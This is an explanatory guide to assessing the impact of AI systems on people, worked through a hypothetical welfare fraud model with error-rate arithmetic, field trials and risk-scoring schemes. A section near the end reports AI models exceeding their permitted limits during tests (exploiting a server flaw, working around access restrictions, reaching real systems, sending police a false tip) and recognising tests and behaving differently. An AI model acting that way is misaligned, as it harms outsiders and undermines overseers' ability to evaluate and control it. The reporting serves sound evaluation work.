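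The logging draft nevertheless shows how the effects on people can determine how much of a property a system needs. It defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, including economic interference and interference they do not know about. The provider must consider whether any harm is irreversible. If so, the logs have to last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. If an eviction came eight months after a suspension, a deployer that kept its logs for only the six-month legal minimum would already have deleted the evidence.

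The document on fundamental rights impact assessments will probably have less influence than the AI Office's mandatory template. It is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, so an agency that follows it gains no legal presumption.

On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop these texts, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). This matters to claimants' groups because what a provider has to record can depend on a few words in the definition of harm, and readers currently have to buy the logging draft to read it in full.

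### From a property to a person

A characteristic belongs in an impact assessment when the assessor can connect it to someone the system affects. The table shows these connections for the fraud model, using NIST's seven characteristics and the EU requirement of human oversight.

| Characteristic | Evidence | Who is affected if it fails | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Share of honest claims that the model flags, on the agency's own past cases | Honest claimant | Payment stops and the rent is late |
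| Safe | Records of what happened to people during earlier suspensions | Claimant with diabetes | Skips meals, falls ill |
| Secure and resilient | Results of a simulated attack, and of a day's work with the system switched off | Everyone with a claim on file | Identity theft; late payments during a breakdown |
| Accountable and transparent | The letter that claimants receive; the name of the official responsible | Claimant who doesn't know that a model was involved | Challenges the wrong thing, or nothing |
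| Explainable and interpretable | A trial in which officers explain a sample of scores | Claimant confused with someone of the same name | The officer cannot see the mix-up, so the suspension drags on |
| Privacy-enhanced | A list of who can open a file, and of who has done so | Claimant who has fled a violent partner | The partner learns the new address |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | False alarm rates for each group | Lone parents and their children | More of them lose income than others in the same position |
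| Human oversight | How often officers overrule a high score, and how long they spend on a file | Anyone wrongly flagged | Nobody corrects the model's mistake |

Each row omits what the agency does with the output, so the assessor has to supply it. For instance, the gap between the 12% false alarm rate for lone parents and the 3% rate for everyone else is a property of the model on the provider's test data. It becomes an impact because the agency stops payment on every flag. With 30,000 honest claims from lone parents a year, the gap means that 2,700 more families temporarily lose their income. To judge how badly this hurts them, the assessor also needs to know how long a suspension lasts and roughly how much the families have in savings.

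It often helps to read the table from right to left. For example, an assessor who starts with the claimant with diabetes will see that safety applies, and that the evidence is in the agency's complaint files. A software team may decide that safety does not apply, because a program that ranks files cannot physically injure anyone.

### Why a trustworthy system can still do harm

Suppose the provider retrains the model until it wrongly flags only 3% of honest claims in every group, and the model is also secure, uses no more data than it needs and gives a reason for each score. If the agency's caseload has the same mix of households as the provider's test, the agency receives about 285,000 honest claims a year and would still stop payment on 8,550 of them. Making the error rates equal spares 2,700 lone parents from suspension, but the families still wrongly flagged lose their rent money because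 the agency suspends payment before checking their claims.

A system's purpose can also be wrong, as in the satire about processing elderly people into food. Under the definition of validation that NIST uses, evaluators take the intended use as given and look for evidence that the system meets its requirements. An agency might commission a model to find people it has overpaid by mistake, in order to recover the money at once. The better the model worked, the more families would be left short of money because of the agency's errors.

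Appeals raise a similar difficulty. NIST says that transparency is often necessary for redress, but it is not sufficient, because a claimant may receive a clear and accurate explanation and still have no one to appeal to.

The frameworks cover more than their headings suggest. The EU guidelines require redress, so a system without appeals fails one of the seven requirements. NIST gives everyone involved a joint responsibility to determine whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose. The frameworks are therefore not to blame when an agency uses their headings as a checklist. But to find out whether redress works for claimants, or whether the purpose is acceptable, the agency has to study the people affected and the alternatives. That study is an impact assessment, whatever the agency calls it.

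### When a weakness matters little

The agency may also have a model that forecasts how many people will phone on a given day. If nobody can explain its forecasts, the worst likely result is that callers wait longer. Hiring another person to answer the phone would help claimants more than spending months making the model interpretable.

The fraud model could do much less damage in a different procedure, even with the same error rate. If the agency keeps paying until an officer has read the file, the 3,600 wrongful suspensions of lone parents become 3,600 unnecessary checks. The checks are still unpleasant, and lone parents still unfairly face four times as many as they would at everyone else's rate, but families can pay the rent while they answer questions about their bank statements.

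NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", and on the same page that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. These statements are consistent only if "weakest" means the weakest of the characteristics that people depend on in a particular use. An assessor therefore needs to know what the system is used to decide before adding up scores for the seven characteristics or taking the lowest one.

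An agency can abuse this reasoning to excuse any defect by saying that little depends on it. The agency should have to explain in writing why little depends on it, in terms that a claimant could dispute. That explanation may also stop being true. If a manager starts using the call forecast to decide which local offices to close, its weaknesses matter to everyone who relies on those offices.

### When characteristics conflict

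NIST notes that some characteristics can conflict. For example, interpretability can conflict with privacy or accuracy, and privacy can conflict with accuracy when data is scarce. According to NIST, analysis can show how large a conflict is, but the choice depends on values, and organisations should make it openly and be able to justify it.

The benefits agency's hardest conflict is probably between privacy and measuring bias. It can check false alarms among lone parents using household details it already holds, but checking them among ethnic minorities or people with a particular illness requires data that EU law specially protects. Without that data, a minority may suffer a high error rate that nobody notices. Collecting it would let the agency find the error, but every claimant would give up some privacy, and a leak would be most dangerous for the same minority.

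Claimants who volunteer their ethnicity give up some privacy, but there may be too few of them to show whether the model treats their group fairly. Suppose 50 honest claimants from one minority state their ethnicity, and the model has flagged four of them, or 8%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, so the agency could not tell whether the model flags honest claimants from this group at the same rate as everyone else or six times as often. The people who most distrust the agency may also be the least willing to answer.

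The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act supports measuring bias, within limits. The European Parliament and Council call the detection and correction of bias a substantial public interest, and mention risk-scoring tools that can keep certain groups from public services. Deployers may now use sensitive data for this purpose, as providers may, and the permission also covers systems that are not high-risk. Both may use the data only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete it once the bias has been corrected, and may not pass it to others. The ban on sharing protects claimants, but it also stops the agency from sending the records to the provider, which is best placed to repair the model. The agency would have to run the test itself and pass on only the totals.

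Transparency can also conflict with security. If the agency publishes exactly which answers raise a score, honest claimants can use the list to correct errors, but fraudsters can use it to learn what to hide. The agency could instead publish the kinds of data it uses and give the specific reason only to the person whose payment has stopped. Some fraudsters would compare letters to work out what raises a score, and taxpayers would bear that loss. But if the agency kept the reasons secret, honest claimants would have to guess what proof to send. The agency should normally give the reasons, because a family without income is far less able to absorb a mistake than the public budget is.

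Accuracy and interpretability involve a similar trade-off. Of the 1,000 frauds in the provider's test, the complex model catches 600, while a simple table of points might catch 540. The complex model saves more money, but an officer who can see the points may clear an honest claimant in a day instead of a week.

In each case, an entry such as "the agency has balanced privacy and fairness" is worthless because it leaves out who lost. A useful entry would record the option chosen, the people it disadvantages and roughly how many there are, what the agency will do for them, and who accepted this on the agency's behalf. The EU expert group wrote that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form.

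### What else trustworthiness evaluation includes

An organisation that evaluates trustworthiness needs to do more than assess impacts. ISO/IEC places impact assessment alongside risk management, conformity assessment and governance by the organisation's leaders. It also has separate documents on the robustness of neural networks, unwanted bias, and transparency and explainability, and is developing a series on testing.

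The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, including for fraud detection. It has 16 components (OCC, 2026). Some would be familiar to an impact assessor, such as defined purpose, privacy and human control. Others mostly concern whether the bank can run the system competently: supplier risk, operational resilience, cybersecurity, performance monitoring, internal audit, and "independent challenge", in which people who did not build the system question it. No component's title mentions customers, although the rules on compliance and risk classification may protect them.

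The benefits agency's assessor needs to see the results of all this work and ask what each would mean for a claimant, but does not have to repeat the work. If a security test finds that a clerk in any office can open any file, the assessment has to include the danger to the claimant hiding from a violent partner. If an audit finds that the provider is close to bankruptcy, the assessor should find out who would correct the model's errors after the provider closed, and whether the agency could still pay people on time.

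## How an impact assessment differs from technical testing

Technical testing measures how the benefits agency's fraud model behaves. The impact assessment also has to assess how that behaviour would affect claimants and whether the agency should accept those effects.

| | Technical testing | AI impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often does the model flag an honest claim? | What happens to the honest people it flags, and can the agency justify it? |
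| Object | The model, or the software around it | The whole claims process, including officers, letters, queues and appeals |
| Evidence | Results on a set of claims with known answers | Test results, payment records, complaints, interviews with claimants, the law |
| Timing | Once there is a model to run, and again after each new version | Before the agency chooses a model, and for as long as it uses one |
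| Who judges | Engineers, against criteria they set beforehand | An official who answers for the decision, ideally after hearing from claimants |

Reuel and colleagues compare an assessment to an essay exam, and an evaluation, their word for structured testing, to a standardised test. An evaluator decides in advance what to measure, which makes it possible to compare many models on equal terms. An evaluator who changed the questions halfway through could no longer compare a new model with an earlier one. An assessor leaves the scope open so that unexpected findings can change it. For example, if a claimant mentions that landlords have started to refuse tenants on benefits, the assessor can talk to landlords.

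Some methods fall between impact assessment and technical testing. Canada's scored questionnaire is an impact assessment in the form of a standardised test. Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, counts as testing, but good attackers follow up whatever they find.

In technical testing, competent engineers who run the same model on the same claims should get the same error rate. An impact assessment also involves judgments, such as whether the savings justify a few evictions, on which competent assessors could disagree even if they agree on every figure. More data would not settle that disagreement, so the decision-maker should be someone claimants can name and challenge.

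### From an error rate to a number of people

Suppose the provider releases a new version of the fraud model. In tests, it catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The agency plans to run it on 100,000 claims and expects 2,000 of them to be fraudulent.

The model would catch 1,600 of the 2,000 frauds (80%) and flag 4,900 of the 98,000 honest claims (5%). Officers would therefore receive 6,500 flagged claims, and 75% of them would be honest.

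The model is still far better than picking claims at random, which would find about 130 frauds among 6,500 claims instead of 1,600. But honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of honest claimants produces more flags than catching most of the fraud. An officer who has heard that the model "catches 80% of fraud" could easily assume that a flagged claimant is 80% likely to be a fraudster, when the likelihood is 25%.

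That figure depends on how common fraud is. In the provider's test of the earlier version, 5% of claims were fraudulent. At that rate, the new version would flag 4,000 frauds and 4,750 honest claims, and only 54% of the flagged claims would be honest. The assessor should therefore use the agency's own fraud rate, even if the model's error rates come from the provider.

The assessor can then work out who bears the errors. Suppose a fifth of honest claimants filled in the form in their second language, and the model wrongly flags 10% of them:

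| Claims | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% |
| Honest, form in a second language | 19,600 | 1,960 | 10% |
| Honest, everyone else | 78,400 | 2,940 | 3.75% |
| All | 100,000 | 6,500 | 6.5% |

Second-language claimants make 20% of the honest claims but receive 40% of the wrongful flags. If the model flagged their honest claims at the same rate as everyone else's, it would flag 735 instead of 1,960.

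The assessment can also improve the test. The agency's assessor heard from an advice charity that claimants reading in a second language often misread a question about rent. Until then, the provider may have had no reason to split its test results by language.

### What no test supplies

The test gives the agency a good estimate of how many honest people it would suspend, but not of how long their payments would stop. If officers open each file within a week, 4,900 suspensions add up to 4,900 weeks without benefits. If the queue is five weeks long, they add up to 24,500 weeks, even though the model and its test score are the same. The agency's payment records should show how long past suspensions lasted.

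The test also does not show how a suspension affects a household, which depends partly on the household's savings. To find out, the agency needs to interview people it has suspended before, and perhaps consult debt advisers' records.

It is harder to establish whether appeals work, because their success rate can mislead. Suppose that, of the 4,900 honest claimants whose payments were wrongly stopped, 490 appeal and officers quickly restore payment to 441. The agency could truthfully report that 90% of honest claimants' appeals succeed. But the appeals process would have corrected only 9% of the errors, and everyone else would have waited for the ordinary check to finish. The assessor needs to find out why so few people appealed, for example whether the letter gave a phone number that nobody answered.

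### Why a test result may not hold in use

Even the 5% false alarm rate may be wrong. The provider may have tested the model on claims from before a change in the benefit rules. If a recession brings in thousands of self-employed people with irregular incomes, a model trained on people with steady wages may flag them as suspicious. A false alarm rate of 8% would mean 7,840 wrongful suspensions instead of 4,900.

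A test can also be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure what its users think it measures. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but the agency's old records may use the same label for every overpayment, including those to people who misread the form. The test would then count honest mistakes as correctly detected fraud. If half of the 1,600 supposed frauds among the 6,500 flagged claimants were mistakes, 5,700 of those flagged would be honest.

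This problem is common in AI testing. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Nearly all had at least one weakness in validity, 21.7% did not define what they claimed to measure, and only 16% came with any statistical testing of the benchmark itself.

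People's behaviour also changes the results. Fraudsters may learn which answers to avoid. If the model's catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, it would flag 1,000 frauds and the same 4,900 honest claims, so the agency would gain less but harm honest claimants just as much. Ordinary users can be unpredictable too. In an experiment cited by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 15 leading language models did about 39% worse, on average, when instructions arrived over several messages instead of all at once. Newer models may do better, but a benchmark of single questions would not show this.

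### What field trials add

In a field test, people use the system under realistic conditions while researchers record what happens. According to *Reality Check* (2025), a benchmark focuses on the model or system, while a field test can focus on how people behave with it in a particular setting. The model is also less likely to have seen the test material in training, because nobody can predict what thousands of testers will type.

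The benefits agency could give the same files to two groups of officers and show the scores to only one group. If the officers who see the scores clear fewer of the honest claimants, the scores are making their decisions worse, which the agency could not have learned by testing the model alone. The agency could also send two versions of its letter and count how many people reply to each. It should keep paying everyone during the trial, because a trial that stops real payments is not much different from using the system, and the agency should assess the impact before using it.

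NIST, the US measurement agency, runs a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) gives the aim as improving risk and impact assessments. In a companion document, NIST contrasts ARIA, which directly observes people using AI, with approaches that rely on probabilities and predictions.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the pilot's report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, records that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each of the three scenarios stood in for a more serious risk. In one, applications had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. In another, they planned meals around people's diets, to represent risks from personalisation such as harmful bias. In the third, they gave travel advice, to test whether a model would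 state falsehoods with confidence.

NIST tested the applications in three ways:

- **Model testing** used a fixed list of prompts.
- **Red teaming** had people try to make the application break its rules. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), any adult living in the United States could enter the online qualifying round.
- **Field testing** had people use the application for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal that they might cook.

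Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. The labelling could be hard. In one set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, annotators answered "unable to determine" 111 times (NIST, 2025, appendices).

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives results for three of the applications. The scores cover only each application's validity and reliability, on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk.

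| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Readers cannot use the columns to rank the applications, because each application had a different task. But the rows show that results depended heavily on the kind of test. The television guide did fairly well on the fixed prompts and worse with real users, who found it unhelpful and incomplete. The meal planner did better with real users than on the fixed prompts.

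Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, the model may have struggled with automated single prompts, or the prompts may have been unlike real use. The first can explain only part of the gap, because annotators answered five of the same questions about both the scripted dialogues and the field tests, and their scores averaged 6.30 and 2.84 respectively. The prompts give some support to the third. One asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Few people would ask for that, although a good meal planner should be able to handle the request.

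The overall score also depends on how the researchers combined the three results. They took the highest, which suits an assessor who wants to know about the worst problem. An average would have given the meal planner 4.16 instead of 6.30, so an agency that receives only an overall score from a provider should ask how the provider calculated it.

These figures are rough because there were 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, a single engineer typically ran the scripted prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues had not yet worked out the uncertainty in the scores. The questionnaire asked how likely people were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether they did or whether it made them ill. The participants were also the application's users, whereas a benefit claimant bears the consequences of a system that somebody else uses. ARIA's methods could show how an officer responds to a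 fraud score, but the agency would have to adapt them to learn what happens to the claimant.

NIST has since turned the approach into guidance. Its publications list includes an ARIA planning manual, dated 18 September 2026, which NIST says illustrates the parts of such an evaluation. A separate draft framework, the TEVV-Athlon, was open for comment until 6 October (NIST, 2026). The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026) summarises it as a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own risks and objectives.

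### What developers and outsiders report

If the agency's system uses a general-purpose language model, the assessor can look for published tests of that model's social effects. To see how much is available, Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They scored the level of detail on seven subjects from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the test and its context). A vague statement such as "we check for bias" scored 1, and a result with little explanation of the method scored 2.

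| Subject | Developers' release reports with nothing on it | Outside evaluations found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

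Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, against 2.64 for outside evaluations. Part of that difference comes from the method. A developer that ignored privacy scored 0 for privacy, but the researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so outsiders who had not studied privacy got no score for it. Stronger evidence is that about two thirds of developers' release reports had nothing on whether the model works equally well for different groups, which is one of the first things the benefits agency would want to know.

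The scores also measure only how thoroughly the tests were described. Reuel and colleagues did not judge whether the tests were sound, so a detailed description of a bad test could score 3.

In ten interviews, people who worked for model developers gave some reasons for the gaps. One said evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Several subjects are also hard to measure, and there are no reliable methods for privacy and working conditions. Environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, but difficulty cannot explain the drop, since developers had already shown they could do this reporting. Another interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject".

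Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. They can use a model to test it for bias, but they cannot learn from its answers how much the company paid its data labellers. They also concentrate on popular models, especially American and Chinese ones. They may never study a small company's fraud model, so the agency may have to pay for a study. The agency can also require the results of particular tests before it buys a model, which should motivate a developer that tests only to win sales or comply with regulation.

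### Can a test measure effects on people?

ImpactBench is an attempt to test for some of the effects that impact assessments cover, specifically how chatbots affect their users' psychological, physical and social wellbeing. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues drew 809 measures from 26 benchmarks, some of them based on proposals by experts. For example, a model scores well for helping a student reason through a problem and badly for simply doing the work.

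For each measure, one language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model under test. Another language model then judges whether the tested model showed the helpful behaviour or avoided the harmful one. The researchers tested ten leading models in 48,540 conversations, six per measure for each model. The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%.

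This is more realistic than a list of single questions, because a chatbot can encourage dependence gradually without any one reply looking bad. Unlike a year-long study of users, the method is also cheap enough to repeat whenever a company releases a model. Anyone can inspect the transcripts behind a score, so a psychologist who thinks the judge confused kindness with flattery can point to the conversation.

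But the users in these conversations are simulated, so ImpactBench measures a model's behaviour, and readers have to infer its effect on people. Research may support that inference, and contributors have to justify each new measure, but a conversation with a simulated teenager cannot show whether a real one would become lonelier or fail an exam. The simulated users also put pressure on the model, so the 53.1% figure is a poor guide to how often chatbots harm people in ordinary use. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that researchers ultimately need to connect these behaviours with measured outcomes in people.

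The automated judge adds some error. A majority of experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. If those cases were typical, the experts would dispute about 8,100 of the 48,540 verdicts. This error may not matter when one model does much better than another, but it makes small differences in rank less reliable.

For the benefits agency, ImpactBench's largest limitation is that it covers only people who talk to the model. It could help the agency choose a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, but it would not help with the fraud model, which claimants never use and may not know exists.

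### Models and agents with no fixed use

A provider can test a fraud model on the job it will do, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to test it without knowing whether customers will use it to translate letters, summarise medical evidence or decide who gets paid. Reuel and colleagues note that testing a model for a particular use requires knowledge of the setting, which the developer often lacks.

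It makes sense for the developer to test behaviour that matters in many uses, such as inventing facts, and for each deployer to assess its own use. The danger is that each relies on the other to catch problems. A benefits agency may assume that a famous model is safe to use on claims, while the developer assumes that no agency would let the model stop a payment without checking first.

Developers can widen their tests. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that they consider using language models to generate test cases, and that they work with independent red teams. It also advises them not to ignore a risk just because it is hard to measure, especially if the consequences could be severe. Impact assessors should do the same. If nobody can measure how many people the fraud checks deter from claiming, the assessor should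 still include these people and state that their number is unknown.

Another difficulty is that advanced models may recognise a test and behave differently in it, so good results may not show how a model would treat a claimant. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it withheld the full results of one set of tests that put the model in extreme situations. Anthropic explained in the model's system card, quoted by the software developer Willison, that the model often remarked that it was being tested, and that the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour.

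Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, are even harder to test. An agent that checks a claim might search a property register, write to a landlord and update the claimant's file, and no tester could try every combination of steps. The assessor can start with the agent's permissions. If the agent can only read files and draft letters, an officer has a chance to catch its mistakes. But the assessment of an agent that can change bank details or stop payments has to consider those actions, even if nobody intends the agent to take them. The agency can then test the most dangerous cases, for example by putting a necessary record behind a login and seeing whether the agent stops and asks for help.

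### When a test affects outsiders

An agent with access to the internet can harm people during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real websites and servers. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic believes the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

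Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the police a false tip. It wrote that it remembered "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police received the tip as spam and did not investigate it. They called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

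The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an article that quotes the company's report. A short impact assessment of the test might have found this gap. The owners of some random webpages act on what people send them, and an assessor who asked who would read the model's messages would soon have thought of the police.

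Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, after discovering some transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

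In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). As in Anthropic's own hacking tests, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on its general releases. Removing safeguards helps testers find out what a model can do, but it can also make a test more dangerous than ordinary use.

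In its report on the false tip and similar cases, Anthropic said it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, and an agent may behave differently on a copy of a website than on the real one.

The benefits agency faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. It could test a claims-checking agent on copies of old files, send the agent's messages to a dummy mailbox instead of real landlords, and give it no power to stop payments. The agency would learn less about how landlords respond, but no tenant would have to explain to a landlord why the benefits office had questioned the rent they reported.

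## Rating how serious an impact is

The benefits agency now has a long list of possible effects, from unnecessary phone calls to evictions, and some evidence about each. It cannot deal with them all at once, so it has to rate how serious each one is. The ratings help it decide what to fix first and, under some rules, how much scrutiny the system receives.

### Severity, likelihood, scale and reversibility

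Severity is how bad an effect is for the person who suffers it. Likelihood is the chance of it happening, and scale is the number of people it reaches. Reversibility is how fully it can be undone. A late payment, for example, is much easier to put right than an eviction.

Likelihood and scale are easy to confuse. The newer version of the fraud model would wrongly stop payment on 4,900 of 98,000 honest claims. If one in 50 of those suspensions led to an eviction, 98 households would be evicted. Each honest claimant's chance of eviction would be one in a thousand, which most people would call unlikely, but the agency could be practically certain that it would cause some evictions. An assessor who writes only "unlikely" hides this predictable result, so the entry should give both the individual chance and the expected number.

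Records of past suspensions are the best evidence of likelihood, but the agency may not have kept them. The New Zealand Government's *Assess the likelihood of risks happening* warns that a lack of figures on how often something happens does not mean it is unlikely. The same guidance tells assessors to first assume that no controls are in place. The benefits agency would therefore rate a suspension as if nobody could appeal, and then rate it again with appeals taken into account. A large drop between the two ratings would be questionable if appeals corrected only 9% of the errors.

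### The common grid

Many organisations combine severity and likelihood in a grid, often called a risk matrix. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, the bands on each side can be words, rough frequencies such as once a year at one site, or exact numerical ranges. Each cell then holds a word, a number or a priority. A simple version numbers the bands and multiplies them:

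| Severity | Unlikely (1) | Possible (2) | Likely (3) | Almost certain (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Significant (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Serious (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Grave (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

In this grid, an almost certain but minor nuisance, such as an extra phone call, scores 4, and so does a small chance that a claimant with diabetes dies after skipping meals. Hardly anyone would treat the two as equally urgent. The multiplication is also less exact than it looks, because the numbers only rank harms, so a serious harm isn't necessarily three times as bad as a minor one.

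Verbal ratings avoid the false arithmetic of numerical scores, but people interpret the words differently. One officer may take "significant" hardship to mean a missed meal, while another takes it to mean a missed month's rent. The New Zealand Government's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* therefore treats definitions of each category as essential.

Human rights assessors tend to give severity more weight than likelihood. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), an early proposal for the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, does so at two stages. In the preliminary stage, assessors calculate severity by adding the gravity of a harm to a figure for the number of people affected, and severity counts for more than likelihood in the overall index. In the later, full assessment, they rank harms by severity and consider likelihood only afterwards,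 if at all.

Under that second rule, a claimant's death ranks above any number of phone calls. But an agency with few staff could then spend months on a remote possibility while thousands of families wait for their rent money. Using likelihood to choose between harms of similar severity mostly avoids this.

### Mantelero's model, step by step

The most fully worked-out scale for the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) comes from a project of the Catalan data protection authority. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, apply it to real systems in education, staff management, cancer treatment and care for older people. The assessor works through one right at a time and rates four things:

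| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to overcome the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Improbable or highly improbable | Few or very few of the people identified | Minor | No real problem, such as time spent correcting information |
| Medium | May occur | Some of them | Significant | Some difficulty, such as extra costs, fear or stress |
| High | High probability | Most of them | Serious | Serious difficulty, such as economic loss or worse health |
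| Very high | Very likely | Almost all of them | Serious or even irreversible | Impossible to overcome, such as lasting illness or death |

The steps are as follows.

1. Describe the system and its setting, and list the rights and people it could affect. If it is clear that nobody faces any harm, the assessment can stop here.
2. For each right, rate probability and exposure, and combine them in a four-by-four grid to get the likelihood.
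3. Rate gravity and effort, and combine them in a second grid to get the severity. Gravity takes in the intensity of the interference, its consequences and how long it lasts, as well as the vulnerability of the group.
4. Combine likelihood and severity in a third grid to get the overall impact on that right.
5. Choose measures to prevent or reduce the harm, then rate likelihood and severity again. The result is the residual risk.
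6. Repeat the cycle until the residual risk is acceptable, and again whenever the technology or its setting changes.

Experienced people needed two or three meetings of up to three hours each for a first round, so the time required is a weak reason to skip the exercise.

Mantelero told the Catalan Data Protection Authority in an interview that the scale has four levels because people given three or five tend to choose the middle one. He also said the levels are descriptive, not mathematical. Two assessors might easily disagree about where "high probability" ends and "very likely" begins, and adding percentage ranges to the definitions would help them apply the levels consistently.

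One right the fraud model affects is the right to social assistance. The probability of wrongful suspensions is very high, because the provider's test points to 4,900 of them. Exposure is low, because they affect 5% of honest claimants. The assessment model measures exposure among people who may be subject to the system, not the whole population. Gravity is high for a family that loses its rent money. Effort is also high, because the assessment model gives economic loss as an example at that level. Severity is therefore high.

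Likelihood is harder to rate. A very high probability combined with a low exposure falls in a cell marked "L/VH", and the cell's colour determines which level applies. The designers of any grid have to choose a rule for such cases. If the rule favours the lower rating, a harm that is certain to occur looks moderate because it affects a small share of people. The assessor should write the figure of 4,900 next to the rating and make a separate entry for any group that suffers more errors.

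Four separate ratings show what each measure changes, which a single score would obscure. If the provider retrains the model and halves the false alarms, exposure falls, but a suspension is as bad as before for each family that still suffers one. If the agency keeps paying until an officer has read the file, the same number of people face a check, but gravity and effort drop sharply.

### How Canada calculates a score

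Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) produces one score for the whole project. Each answer carries a fixed number of points. The Government of Canada publishes these weights with the tool's source code, so outsiders can look up how much each answer adds. The table gives the maximum for each of the six risk areas, with invented scores for the benefits agency, treated here as a federal department:

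| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Fraud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 98 |

The 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for other measures. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from its raw impact score; otherwise, it deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. A score of up to 25% puts a project in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything above that in Level IV. Officially, the four levels mean little to no, moderate, high and very high impact.

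The fraud model scores 98 out of 169 points, or 58%, which puts it in Level III. The score falls by 15% only if the project earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6. Sixty-one points therefore leave the score unchanged, while 62 reduce it to 83.3, or 49%, and move the project to Level II. The directive attaches lighter duties to Level II, so one mitigation point can reduce what the project is required to do.

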